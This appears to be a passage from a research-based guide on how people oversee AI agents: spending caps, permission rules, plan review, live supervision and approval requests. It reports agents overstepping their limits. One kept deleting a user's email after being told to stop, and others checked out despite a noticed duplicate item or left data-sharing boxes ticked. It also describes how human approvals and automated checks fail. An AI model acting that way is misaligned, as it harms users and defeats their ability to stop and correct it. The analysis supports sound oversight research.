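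A spending cap limits the size of a mistake but not the number of mistakes. A $600 cap stops an agent from buying a $900 fare, but not from buying a bad one for $587. It also does little to prevent small extras, such as $12 of travel insurance on a ticket well under the limit. A cap also blocks the right option when it costs slightly more than the limit, and some users will respond by setting the cap too high to do much good.

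If a spending limit appears only in the prompt, the user relies on the agent to count tax and fees toward it. A prepaid card holding $600 blocks any larger charge.

### Allow, ask or never

Users can also forbid certain kinds of action, such as deleting files or posting in public. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people protect themselves better when they write such rules in advance. The 113 American participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

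One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

People who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action and 54% in the group with the AI reviewer. The main reason is that they rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most actions during the run, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested ones they saw. The group that reviewed every action approved only 40% of the same actions.

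Yan's study can't explain that difference because it didn't ask participants for their reasons, though having already set rules may have made them feel protected. After correction for multiple tests, the comparison with the AI reviewer is no longer statistically significant, but the comparison with full approval still is. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. Participants had nothing of their own at stake and finished in about 11 minutes, so the exact rates may not apply to people's real accounts.

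The study also gives a rough idea of how often "never" rules block actions the task requires. Both of the actions that touched private information were unrequested, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only unwanted actions. Ten of the 35 people set one, and their rules stopped 20 unwanted actions. In the other three categories, which mixed requested and unrequested actions, people set only six "never" rules, which blocked 11 unwanted actions and 11 that the task required. A ban therefore works well for actions the task never needs, such as reading private messages to book a taxi. For spending money or sending messages, a narrower rule makes more sense, such as allowing messages to only one named person.

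Any such rule needs software that enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Enforcement software also makes mistakes. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories so that it could apply users' rules to them. In a simulated test, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

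### Reading the plan first

Users can catch a wrong assumption in an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. If the agent's plan for Lisbon includes "exclude departures before noon", the traveller can remove that line before the agent applies the filter. Reading the plan takes a few minutes, and the plan can't cover what the agent hasn't found yet.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four oversight strategies in a study with 48 participants on live websites. It describes strategies by their delegation structure (how the person and the agent divide the work) and engagement level (how closely the person is involved). For example, a traveller could agree a plan with the agent and then let it work alone, or skip the plan and follow every click.

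The agent took fewer problematic actions when people used plan-based strategies. But once such an action was visible, those people did not have as large an advantage in correcting it. Across all four strategies, the choice of strategy affected how often people faced a problem more reliably than whether they fixed it. No strategy was best on every rating. Participants' accounts suggest that a stop button was not enough for people to intervene, because they also had to recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement. With 48 participants and four strategies, the direction of these results deserves more weight than any fine ranking.

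An earlier and larger experiment is less encouraging about plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked through six simulated errands with an agent built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. About half could edit the agent's plan, and the rest had to accept it. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan that scored 5 out of 5 or distrusted one that scored lower.

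| Errand | Score of original plan | Average score when people could edit | People with calibrated trust in the plan, across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Weekday alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97% |
| Return flight | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85% |

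Most people trusted whatever plan they had, which made them look well calibrated when it was good and badly calibrated when it was flawed. Overall calibration was about 50% whether or not people could edit the plan. The alarm task was the only one where editing made a significant difference, and it made calibration worse.

Editing also lowered the quality of the plans slightly on average. It helped with the currency exchanges, where the original plan had combined two transactions into one step and the agent would carry out only one of them. With editing, 10% to 13% of participants got a correct result, while none did without it. But people made some good plans worse. The agent set the alarms correctly for 89% to 95% of those who left the plan alone and for 75% to 82% of those who could change it. Planning with the agent was also more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

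A weakness of the calibration measure is that it scores the plan as written, not the outcome. When the agent worked alone, the flawed credit card plan led to a correct payment 78% of the time, so the people the researchers marked down for trusting it were usually right about the outcome. The Japan plan was perfect as written, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request and succeeded only 6% of the time when left alone. Even a careful reading of the plan wouldn't have revealed this problem, and the researchers counted people who trusted the plan as well calibrated.

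Both results can hold because Chen and colleagues counted what the agent did, while He and colleagues measured whether people's trust was justified. A plan can keep an agent out of trouble without making its user better at judging when to trust it. The finding that users did not improve as much at correcting visible problems is consistent with this.

The studies still conflict somewhat, since He and colleagues found that editing made plans slightly worse. Much of the benefit in the newer study may have come from the agent having to commit to a course of action, and less from the user improving it. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the tasks, websites and models also differed. If it is correct, users would have reason to check the plan for missing or unwanted steps, correct those and leave the rest alone. They would also have reason to stay alert even when the plan looks sensible.

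### Turning "buy me running shoes" into an instruction

An agent that receives only the words "buy me running shoes" has to choose the model, size, price and shop by itself. A more careful user might write:

> Buy one pair of Brooks Ghost running shoes, men's size 10, standard width. Spend at most $140, including tax and delivery. Order only from Brooks's own website or from REI, and only if the shop itself is the seller. If black is out of stock, dark blue or grey is fine, but don't change the model, size or width. If neither shop has a pair that fits these conditions, buy nothing and send me the closest options. Stop after one order.

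| Clause | Errors it blocks | Errors it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Price cap | A $220 pair, or a cheaper pair with delivery charges that take it past $140 | Paying $139 when the other shop charges $110; starting a free trial that becomes a paid membership next month |
| Seller limits | An unknown shop, or a marketplace seller who may send a counterfeit | A fake site that the agent mistakes for Brooks's; an approved shop that charges for returns |
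| Substitution rule | A different model, a half size up, or bright orange | Last year's version of the same model, which may fit differently |
| Stopping condition | Searching indefinitely, settling for a near miss, or deliberately buying a spare pair | Wrongly concluding that a pair qualifies; ordering twice because the first confirmation page didn't load |

The substitution rule above lets the agent choose the colour but leaves decisions about fit to the user. This addresses a complaint people had about Operator. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of interface designs that steer people into choices against their interest, participants were frustrated when the agent chose among several acceptable options without asking them. According to the study, manipulative defaults and hidden terms are also more likely to go unnoticed when an agent acts without the user's input.

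The longer instruction takes a minute or two to write and may not result in a purchase. If the only pair of shoes in stock costs $142, which is $2 over the cap, the agent should buy nothing, although the user would probably have paid the difference. Asking the agent for the closest options makes this less of a problem, because the user can then raise the cap.

Some of the clauses are also easier than others to enforce without relying on the agent. A prepaid card can cap how much the agent spends. A payment mandate, a signed digital record of what the user authorised the agent to buy and on what terms, could restrict the seller as well as the price. The substitution rule depends on the agent's judgement, because the agent has to decide whether "Ghost GTX" counts as the same model.

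The instruction doesn't stop the agent from adding a $9 pair of socks to reach free delivery. The order would still cost less than $140, come from an approved shop and include the right shoes. Adding "Don't add anything else to the order" would prevent this, but many users won't think to include it until they receive something they didn't ask for.

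## Watching an agent work and stepping in

A user who watches the agent buy those running shoes may see the $9 socks go into the cart and remove them before the agent pays. Watching lets users catch mistakes that no one anticipated in the instructions. But the user has to be looking at the right moment, realise that something is wrong and act before the order goes through. Researchers who studied pilots and plant operators found decades ago that people struggle with all three, and their experiments give some idea of how well a person will supervise an agent.

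### What older automation did to its supervisors

Companies often automate a process because a machine can run it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is running it properly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out this irony in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. In laboratory studies she cited, even highly motivated people could effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working.

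Bainbridge also expected operators to find it hard to take over. In plants under manual control, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring has no such preparation when they suddenly have to act. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it, so Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot used the rudder to make up for a gradually failing engine. The pilot didn't know about the engine until the autopilot failed, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew recovered it.

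Her paper draws on other people's research, not an experiment of its own. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested one of the problems directly. Forty people used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and the researchers recorded whether people caught the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed low or high throughout in some conditions, and switched between the two every ten minutes in another.

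After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching failures when the routine's reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This suggests that people neglected the automated task because they had other work to do and the routine's constant reliability gave them no reason to change their opinion of it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, reports complacency among experts as well as beginners and concludes that simple practice can't overcome it.

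People who stop operating a system can also lose track of its state, which researchers call being out of the loop. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that helps make decisions, and then had the program fail. Poorer awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss most likely happened because people were passively taking in the program's conclusions instead of working things out themselves.

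A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments of this type, all comparing lower and higher degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, where 1 means that performance always improved as automation increased and −1 means that it always got worse. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the job themselves. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline as automation increased (−0.29). The harm looked greatest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation for taking over in those experiments was −0.90, but only two of them had measured it.

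Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the result applies to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and those four show no consistent pattern. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, more automation made no difference to routine performance and was associated with better awareness of the situation. They accept that the meta-analysis may predict how people behave on simple tasks they can learn in a few hours.

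### Which of these findings apply to agents

Someone supervising a shopping agent is as untrained as the students, but an errand can unfold in as many ways as a plant operator's work, so neither group's results apply perfectly. The complacency result probably applies best, because people delegate errands to free themselves for other tasks, and other tasks kept Parasuraman and colleagues' participants from noticing failures. A user whose dot has filed forty receipts correctly also has little reason to check the next one.

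An agent's reliability varies from task to task, and in the experiment, varying reliability kept people more alert. But that would help only if users saw the agent's failures, because an unreliable agent will look reliable if most of its failures are invisible. More reliable agents won't necessarily solve this either. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of research on overseeing autonomous systems, describes an "automation conundrum": the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less aware its operators are and the less likely they are to take over successfully when needed.

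Agents can also hide a problem by working around it. If an airline's website won't load, the agent may book the same flight through a reseller. The booking seems to have gone smoothly, and the user may not find out that the reseller has worse refund terms until they need to cancel.

Some of the other findings apply less well to agents. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people waiting for a rare signal on a quiet display. An agent's screen changes every few seconds, so the user's difficulty is spotting the one change that matters. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose manual skills such as timing, but booking a flight by hand needs little practice. Pausing is also much easier. She distinguished processes that people can shut down with little loss from those they can't, such as an aircraft in flight. Most half-finished bookings can wait while the user thinks.

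Her argument that checking a computer is "an impossible task" also needs adjusting for agents. She was writing about computers that companies installed because human judgement wasn't good enough. People mostly use agents to save time, and they remain the best judges of whether a 6 a.m. departure suits them.

The most important difference is that errands lack the clear ground truth of a flight simulation. On a shopping site, a ticked box that shares the customer's data is a problem only if the customer objects, and many won't notice it.

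### Supervising Operator on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested supervision on 16 mock websites modelled on shops, social networks and video services, each containing a single manipulative design, or dark pattern. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent Operator on the other eight. They used invented personal details and didn't know that the study was about manipulation.

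To supervise, people watched a recording of Operator doing the task, with its written plan in a panel beside it. They could pause the recording to simulate a confirmation request. Letting it continue counted as approving what Operator did, and skipping the task counted as disagreeing. The five manipulations that supervisors avoided least often were:

| Manipulation | What the website did | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when supervising |
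|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | Used confusing wording to obtain consent | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pre-selected defaults | Chose a harmful setting in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure | Pushed people to share information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | Made relevant details look unimportant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | Made an optional account look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

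The researchers' own figures show that supervisors did better in ten of the 16 tasks, the same in four and worse in two, which doesn't support their statement that supervising helped in 14. The four ties were all tasks where everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions, so supervision could not have improved the result. Supervisors did worse in the forced registration task and in one with misleading claims about what other customers had done.

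The percentages also come from groups of only 10 to 12 people. For the pre-selected defaults, 4 of the 12 people working alone avoided the problem, compared with 8 of the 10 supervisors. That difference is large enough to take seriously, though it is the most favourable of 16 comparisons. With forced registration, 4 of the 10 people working alone avoided the problem, compared with 3 of the 12 supervisors, a difference far too small to show that supervising made people worse.

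Much of the improvement may have come from Operator rather than from the people watching it. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator did the same 16 tasks without a supervisor. It avoided the manipulation in 11 of them and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five, which are the ones in the table. If the recordings showed similar runs, supervisors in the other 11 tasks mostly needed only to let the video play. The five tasks in the table are therefore a better test of human judgement, and supervisors' results on them range from good to poor.

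The researchers also counted abandoning a task as avoiding the manipulation. Supervisors often ended a task as soon as Operator did something they didn't expect, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they hadn't noticed. This protects users but leaves the task unfinished. A traveller who cancels whenever the agent skips the fare conditions will never pay for unwanted insurance, but also won't get a ticket to Lisbon.

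Using video probably encouraged this. A real user who spotted a pre-ticked box could untick it and let Operator carry on, but supervisors in the study had to accept the whole recording or give up on the task. In other ways the video made supervising easier than usual, because people could pause it and didn't have to sit through the agent's delays. Each session lasted about an hour and covered 16 tasks, so the study can't show whether people would stay attentive through a long task or after weeks of successful ones.

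### What people miss while watching

Supervisors were somewhat less likely to notice that a website was manipulative. In 66% of cases they said they had noticed nothing manipulative, compared with 59% for people working alone. The difference is small, but supervisors also avoided the tricks more often, which supports the idea that they often escaped a trick without recognising it.

The interviews suggest why. Several people had looked only at the product Operator selected. Two had inspected only the browser tab it opened, so they missed the alternatives in other tabs. One participant said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and decided they might be too small. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling, in which people's attention narrows to the path the agent has taken. On the Lisbon errand,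 someone following the agent might carefully check the $587 fare but never look at the cheaper one further down the page.

The display made this worse. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the written plan and the browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Liang and colleagues' participants had the same trouble with a webpage and a chat panel. Some people supervising Operator stopped watching the browser and read only the plan, which may not match what the agent does.

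Thirteen of the 22 also said they had to guess why Operator had made its choices. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product but wasn't sure. While people are working out what an agent is trying to do, they aren't reading the page for hidden charges. Worse, a plausible guess can make an unchecked choice look justified.

Showing more of the agent's reasoning might help, since agents sometimes mention a problem and then ignore it. When one website secretly added an extra item to the cart, an agent running on Claude 3.7 noted the duplicate and checked out anyway. Two agents remarked that a box for sharing information was already ticked and left it ticked. A user who read those remarks could have stepped in, but would have had to spot them in fast-moving text and recognise that they mattered more than the text around them.

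A display won't help supervisors catch a trick they consider normal. People working alone often created an account they didn't need because they had come to expect it from using other websites. A supervisor with the same habit has no reason to stop an agent from signing up. This plausibly explains the low scores on forced registration in both conditions, and it means that a person is a weak check on an agent when both tend to miss the same tricks.

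### When people take control

People supervising Operator could only approve or quit. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studies what people do when they can take over at any point and hand the task back. Twenty people used CowPilot, an open-source agent that works in the user's browser. Each did ten assigned tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choosing. The 400 recorded sessions form the CowCorpus dataset.

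People did a small part of the work. They took an average of 1.6 out of 8.7 steps on assigned tasks and 0.9 out of 7.0 on tasks they chose themselves. The exact share is uncertain because Guo and colleagues also report a total of 1,476 human steps, while these averages imply only about 500. People may have stepped in less on their own tasks because they were free to choose easy ones, and more than half of those they chose were simple searches for information. The difference is still a little surprising, since they may have cared more about the results.

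Some participants said they stepped in to correct errors, such as when the agent chose a location filter before finishing the product search or repeated a useless action. Others stepped in because the agent had ignored a condition, such as a $100 limit on shoes, or because they hadn't stated a preference. For example, people didn't think to specify a toothpaste brand until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. Watching the agent can therefore help users find out what they want, as well as check whether the agent is doing it.

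People also took over when the agent got stuck on a website, usually at a drop-down menu or a test meant to block bots. Some stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, especially if an earlier error had forced them to repeat a task and they feared another that they couldn't reverse.

To compare people's habits, Guo and colleagues calculated four measures for each person. Suppose a booking takes ten steps, and the user takes over for steps six and seven before letting the agent finish:

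- Frequency is the number of interventions divided by all the steps, here 1/10.
- Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps, here 2/8.
- Position is how far through the task the human steps came on average, here 0.65.
- Handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent resumed, here 1.

An algorithm then sorted the 20 people into four groups according to these measures.

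| Style | When they step in | What they do next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | Let the agent finish |
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | Keep control, often completing the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Sometimes hand control back, sometimes keep it |
| Collaborative | At selected points, and earlier | Consistently hand control back |

The descriptions are useful, but Guo and colleagues chose the number of groups. They set the algorithm to produce four, and it would have done so with almost any 20 people. The same person might also be hands-off with a weather search and hands-on with a $2,000 flight. The styles describe what people did without showing which worked best. A hands-off user may have judged correctly that the agent needed no help or may have missed its mistakes.

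### Predicting when a user will step in

If an agent could predict when its user would want to intervene, it could pause at those points and otherwise carry on. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the user would step in. The models based their predictions on the earlier steps, a screenshot and a description of what the agent was about to do. The researchers left out the hands-off group because its members never stepped in.

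Their best model was right on 85.3% of the test steps, but a program that always predicted no intervention would have been right just as often, because people stepped in on only about one step in seven. The published scores imply that the model predicted eight of the 37 interventions in the test, missed the other 29, and raised eight false alarms.

Guo and colleagues present as a main result that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. However, the untrained models were right on only 18% and 24% of steps, so almost any sensible behaviour would have been a large improvement. On a separate score for how well a model timed its predictions, the best trained model got 0.303, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model with no special training for the task, got 0.293. This experiment gives little evidence that anyone could predict interventions reliably in 2025, though newer models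 may do better.

People nevertheless liked the result. Guo and colleagues added their models to CowPilot so that it asked for help only when a model predicted that the user would step in. They invited the original 20 participants back, four of whom came, and recruited 12 new people. In the latest version of the study, these 16 users rated the new system 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated CowPilot. The six questions included whether people felt in control, whether the agent followed their preferences and whether it saved them time.

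Guo and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole gain to the predictions on the grounds that the rest of the agent had not changed. Most of the people rating the new system had never used the old one, so the comparison is largely between different people at different times. The ratings also measure what users thought of the agent, not whether it made fewer mistakes or whether people caught more of them. Users may like an agent that rarely interrupts partly because they don't find out what went wrong.

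Models trained on users' behaviour learn when people do step in, which isn't the same as when they should. In the dark-pattern study, two-thirds of supervisors failed to avoid the hidden information. A model trained on those supervisors' behaviour would learn to carry on at that point. A model that adapted to a hands-off user would rarely ask them anything, although such a user may be the least likely to notice a mistake unaided. Predicting interventions is a promising way to avoid needless interruptions, but another method has to identify the risks that users overlook.

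### What lets a user stop a mistake in time

Stepping in depends above all on recognising when it is needed, which is why a stop button alone was not enough for Chen and colleagues' participants. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues found a similar problem when they studied people who did a second task while driving with imperfect automation. The drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a pedestrian or a braking car, but they often did not react when the automation failed while the car was moving slowly, presumably because nothing on the road drew their attention.

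When an agent runs an errand, a price that jumps from $587 to $900 stands out, but the word "non-refundable" in small grey type does not. An agent following an attacker's instructions can look much like one doing its job. Bainbridge advises that systems should fail obviously. An agent that did so would announce that it had switched to a reseller or couldn't apply a condition. But an agent can announce only the problems it detects, and it won't recognize a wrong assumption about the wedding on Saturday as a problem.

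Users also need time to act. In CowCorpus, CowPilot took about 12 or 13 seconds per action, which gives a rough idea of how long they have. Someone already watching can stop a bad click in that time if they understand what the agent is about to do. But someone who looks up from another task has little time to work out which site the agent is on, what it has already chosen and why, and faster agents will leave users even less.

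Bainbridge thought that a computer whose decisions people must check in detail should work at a speed they can follow, even if this is inefficient. But slowing down every click would remove much of the point of using an agent. A more practical approach is to slow down only before actions the user can't undo. A traveller can reverse a filter any time before paying, so it hardly matters if they notice it a minute late. If the agent sends an email to the wrong person, the user can't take it back, however soon they notice.

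Dots and Muse can work while their users are away, so often nobody is watching. The user then depends on the agent to alert them, and any delay in seeing the message leaves less time to step in. This is the alarm that Bainbridge recommended, and it has the weakness she identified, since silence can mean either that all is well or that the agent hasn't recognised a problem.

Finally, the control has to work, which it didn't for the researcher in Yan's account whose agent kept deleting messages. A typed "stop" is another instruction the agent has to interpret, and it may not take effect until the current action finishes. A button that halts the software running the agent is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

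Even a reliable stop button leaves the user with a half-finished task. The people in the collaborative group could make a correction and hand the work back, but the agent then has to take account of what they changed. Otherwise it may undo the correction, for example by putting the socks back in the cart. The effect of stopping is hardest to determine in the middle of a payment. A traveller who halts the agent just after it clicks "Buy" may have prevented the purchase, or may have a ticket and a card charge that the agent had no time to report.

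## Answering the agent's requests for approval

Stopping an agent just after it clicks "Buy" may be too late, so many products make the agent stop and ask for approval first. Answering these requests takes much less effort than watching the whole task, but approval works only if the agent asks about the right actions and the user reads each request before answering.

### Which actions make an agent ask

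OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives examples of actions that may need extra review because they affect another service, expose sensitive information or are hard to undo. The examples include sending an email, editing or deleting a file, changing security settings, buying something and sharing health or identity details. This guidance covers apps connected to ChatGPT generally, not dots specifically.

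Users can choose how often ChatGPT asks for approval. Under the strictest setting, it asks before reading anything from an app. Other settings let it read or take low-risk actions without asking, and the loosest removes approval requests altogether. OpenAI leaves the loosest setting out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for a single app. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action instead of asking for approval.

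Dots have their own procedure for payments. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay with a substitute for the user's card number once the user has approved the purchase. It was first available to Pro subscribers in the United States. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects people to delegate more of their purchasing over time, so the rule that users approve each purchase may not last.

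Meta's AI agent, Muse, must ask the user before it sends an email or buys something. The Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can give permission for one transaction or for a set period, and Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks they have already authorised without asking again. Two people who give Muse the same errand may therefore get different numbers of requests.

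Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic switched new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans to "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that when the check blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In late October Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

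Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. In a preview feature, the agent emails a designated reviewer when it needs confirmation or more information, and it stops if nobody answers in time. OpenAI's workplace agents need human approval by default for any action that changes something, but whoever builds the agent can change this default, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

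OpenAI doesn't include signing in to a website among its examples of actions that may need review. With Muse, a user who saves a password has already made much of the decision about signing in.

### What a request shows and leaves out

Requests for approval vary a good deal in how much information they give. The table includes xAI's agent because its documentation is unusually clear about this.

| Request | What the user sees | How the user answers |
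|---|---|---|
| A dot's purchase through ChatGPT Wallet | Merchant, items, total and card | Face ID, a fingerprint or similar |
| An action in an app connected to ChatGPT | The app and the proposed action | Deny, allow once, allow low-risk actions or, in some cases, always allow |
| xAI's Bot | The proposed operation and its inputs | Deny, allow once or always allow |
| Copilot Studio's review email | Names of the agent and tool, who made the tool, the deadline and a link to the activity | Type Yes or No |

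The Wallet request has enough detail for the user to catch a wrong shop or a $900 total. OpenAI's description of what the request shows doesn't mention the refund terms or the sweaters that the dot considered and rejected. A traveller could similarly find nothing wrong with the merchant, item or total for the $587 Lisbon fare, and still end up with a non-refundable ticket for a flight that lands at one in the morning.

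The main fields of Copilot Studio's approval email don't describe the action. To find out what the agent wants to do, the reviewer has to follow the link, find the right step in a map of the agent's activity and open a side panel. Microsoft tells reviewers to look at the activity before they respond, but they can type Yes in the email without doing so.

Pressing some buttons approves more than the action on the screen. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets ChatGPT take future low-risk actions through the same account without asking. Someone in a hurry to add one calendar entry may not realise that they have also changed a setting. OpenAI limits this risk by not offering "Always allow" for actions that need additional safety review.

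A request can also go out of date. If a person answers an hour after the agent asked, the fare may have gone up or the last seats with a suitcase included may have sold out. The agent should check the details again before it pays, and ask again if they have changed.

### When a request is worth making

An agent that asks for approval of every action is tiresome to use, but if it never asks, users can only find its mistakes afterwards. A simple calculation can help decide when it should ask. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked, L the loss if the mistake goes through, and c the burden of interrupting the user, measured in the same units as L. Asking is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c.

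If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c every time and still suffers the loss whenever the action is wrong and they miss it, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is cheaper when

p × d × L > c

Suppose that one purchase in 20 is wrong (p = 0.05), that an attentive user catches 60% of the wrong ones (d = 0.6), and that the user would pay $1 to avoid the time and annoyance of an interruption. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that a wrong purchase loses its full price. Asking for approval of a $400 purchase saves an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × $400 = $12, well above the $1 interruption. For a $5 purchase, it saves only 15 cents, so the agent should buy without asking.

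Habituation, the tendency to respond less and less to something that keeps recurring, lowers d:

| Chance that the user catches a mistake (d) | Expected saving on a $400 purchase | Expected saving on a $5 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $12.00 | $0.15 |
| 20% | $4.00 | $0.05 |
| 5% | $1.00 | $0.01 |

At 5%, the request about the $400 purchase only breaks even. The user faces as much risk as someone whose agent almost never asks for approval, and also has to deal with the interruptions.

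Each request also affects how well the user checks later ones. Suppose the agent asks about ten $5 purchases before a $400 one, and these requests lower the user's chance of catching a mistake in the $400 purchase from 60% to 40%. Together, the ten requests save $1.50 and cost $10 in interruptions. They also reduce the value of asking about the $400 purchase from $12 to $8. A designer who considers each request separately will therefore make the agent ask too often.

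The loss, L, isn't always the price. If a $400 coat has free returns, the buyer might only have to make a trip to the post office, while a $5 trial that renews at $40 a month could cost far more than $5. For an email to a professor or a landlord, L has no obvious dollar value, though the students in *Assistant or Actor?* thought it was high. The formula also leaves out the times when a user refuses something they needed. If that happens often, asking is worth less than the formula gives.

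### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. The company's later announcement, in August 2026, put the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, so it may reflect a change in the requests or in how the company counted them, rather than users becoming less careful.

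People may approve most requests because they have stopped reviewing them. Anthropic leans towards this explanation and calls the problem approval fatigue. It points out that developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Meta executives share the concern, and told Axios that asking about every small action can lead people to approve requests reflexively.

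The other reading is that most of the requests concern harmless actions and should be approved, which Anthropic accepts is probably true. The comparison with plans doesn't show which reading is right, because a developer may reject a safe plan to get a better one but seldom has a reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user is reviewing requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user who refuses those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random has the same rate but stops, on average, only about one of the harmful actions.

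People's settings also don't show whether they read requests carefully. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. About 62% of users had either turned requests off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. These figures show that people found the requests annoying, but people can be annoyed even by requests they read carefully. The share of users with a rule allowing some commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, but this trend across all users doesn't show whether individuals loosen their settings as they gain experience.

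To tell the readings apart, researchers need to know which requests were harmful and how often people refused them. They could have independent reviewers label a sample of real requests, or plant harmful requests at random points among ordinary ones. Recording how long people took to answer and whether they opened the details would also help, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. Following the same people for several weeks would show whether they become less careful over time.

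### Planting a dangerous request

Anthropic ran an experiment of the second kind. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed only six that they refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

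The drop from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, and would make the $400 request in the earlier example roughly break-even instead of clearly worthwhile. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized how late the dangerous request appeared. If it didn't, the people who had answered more than 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

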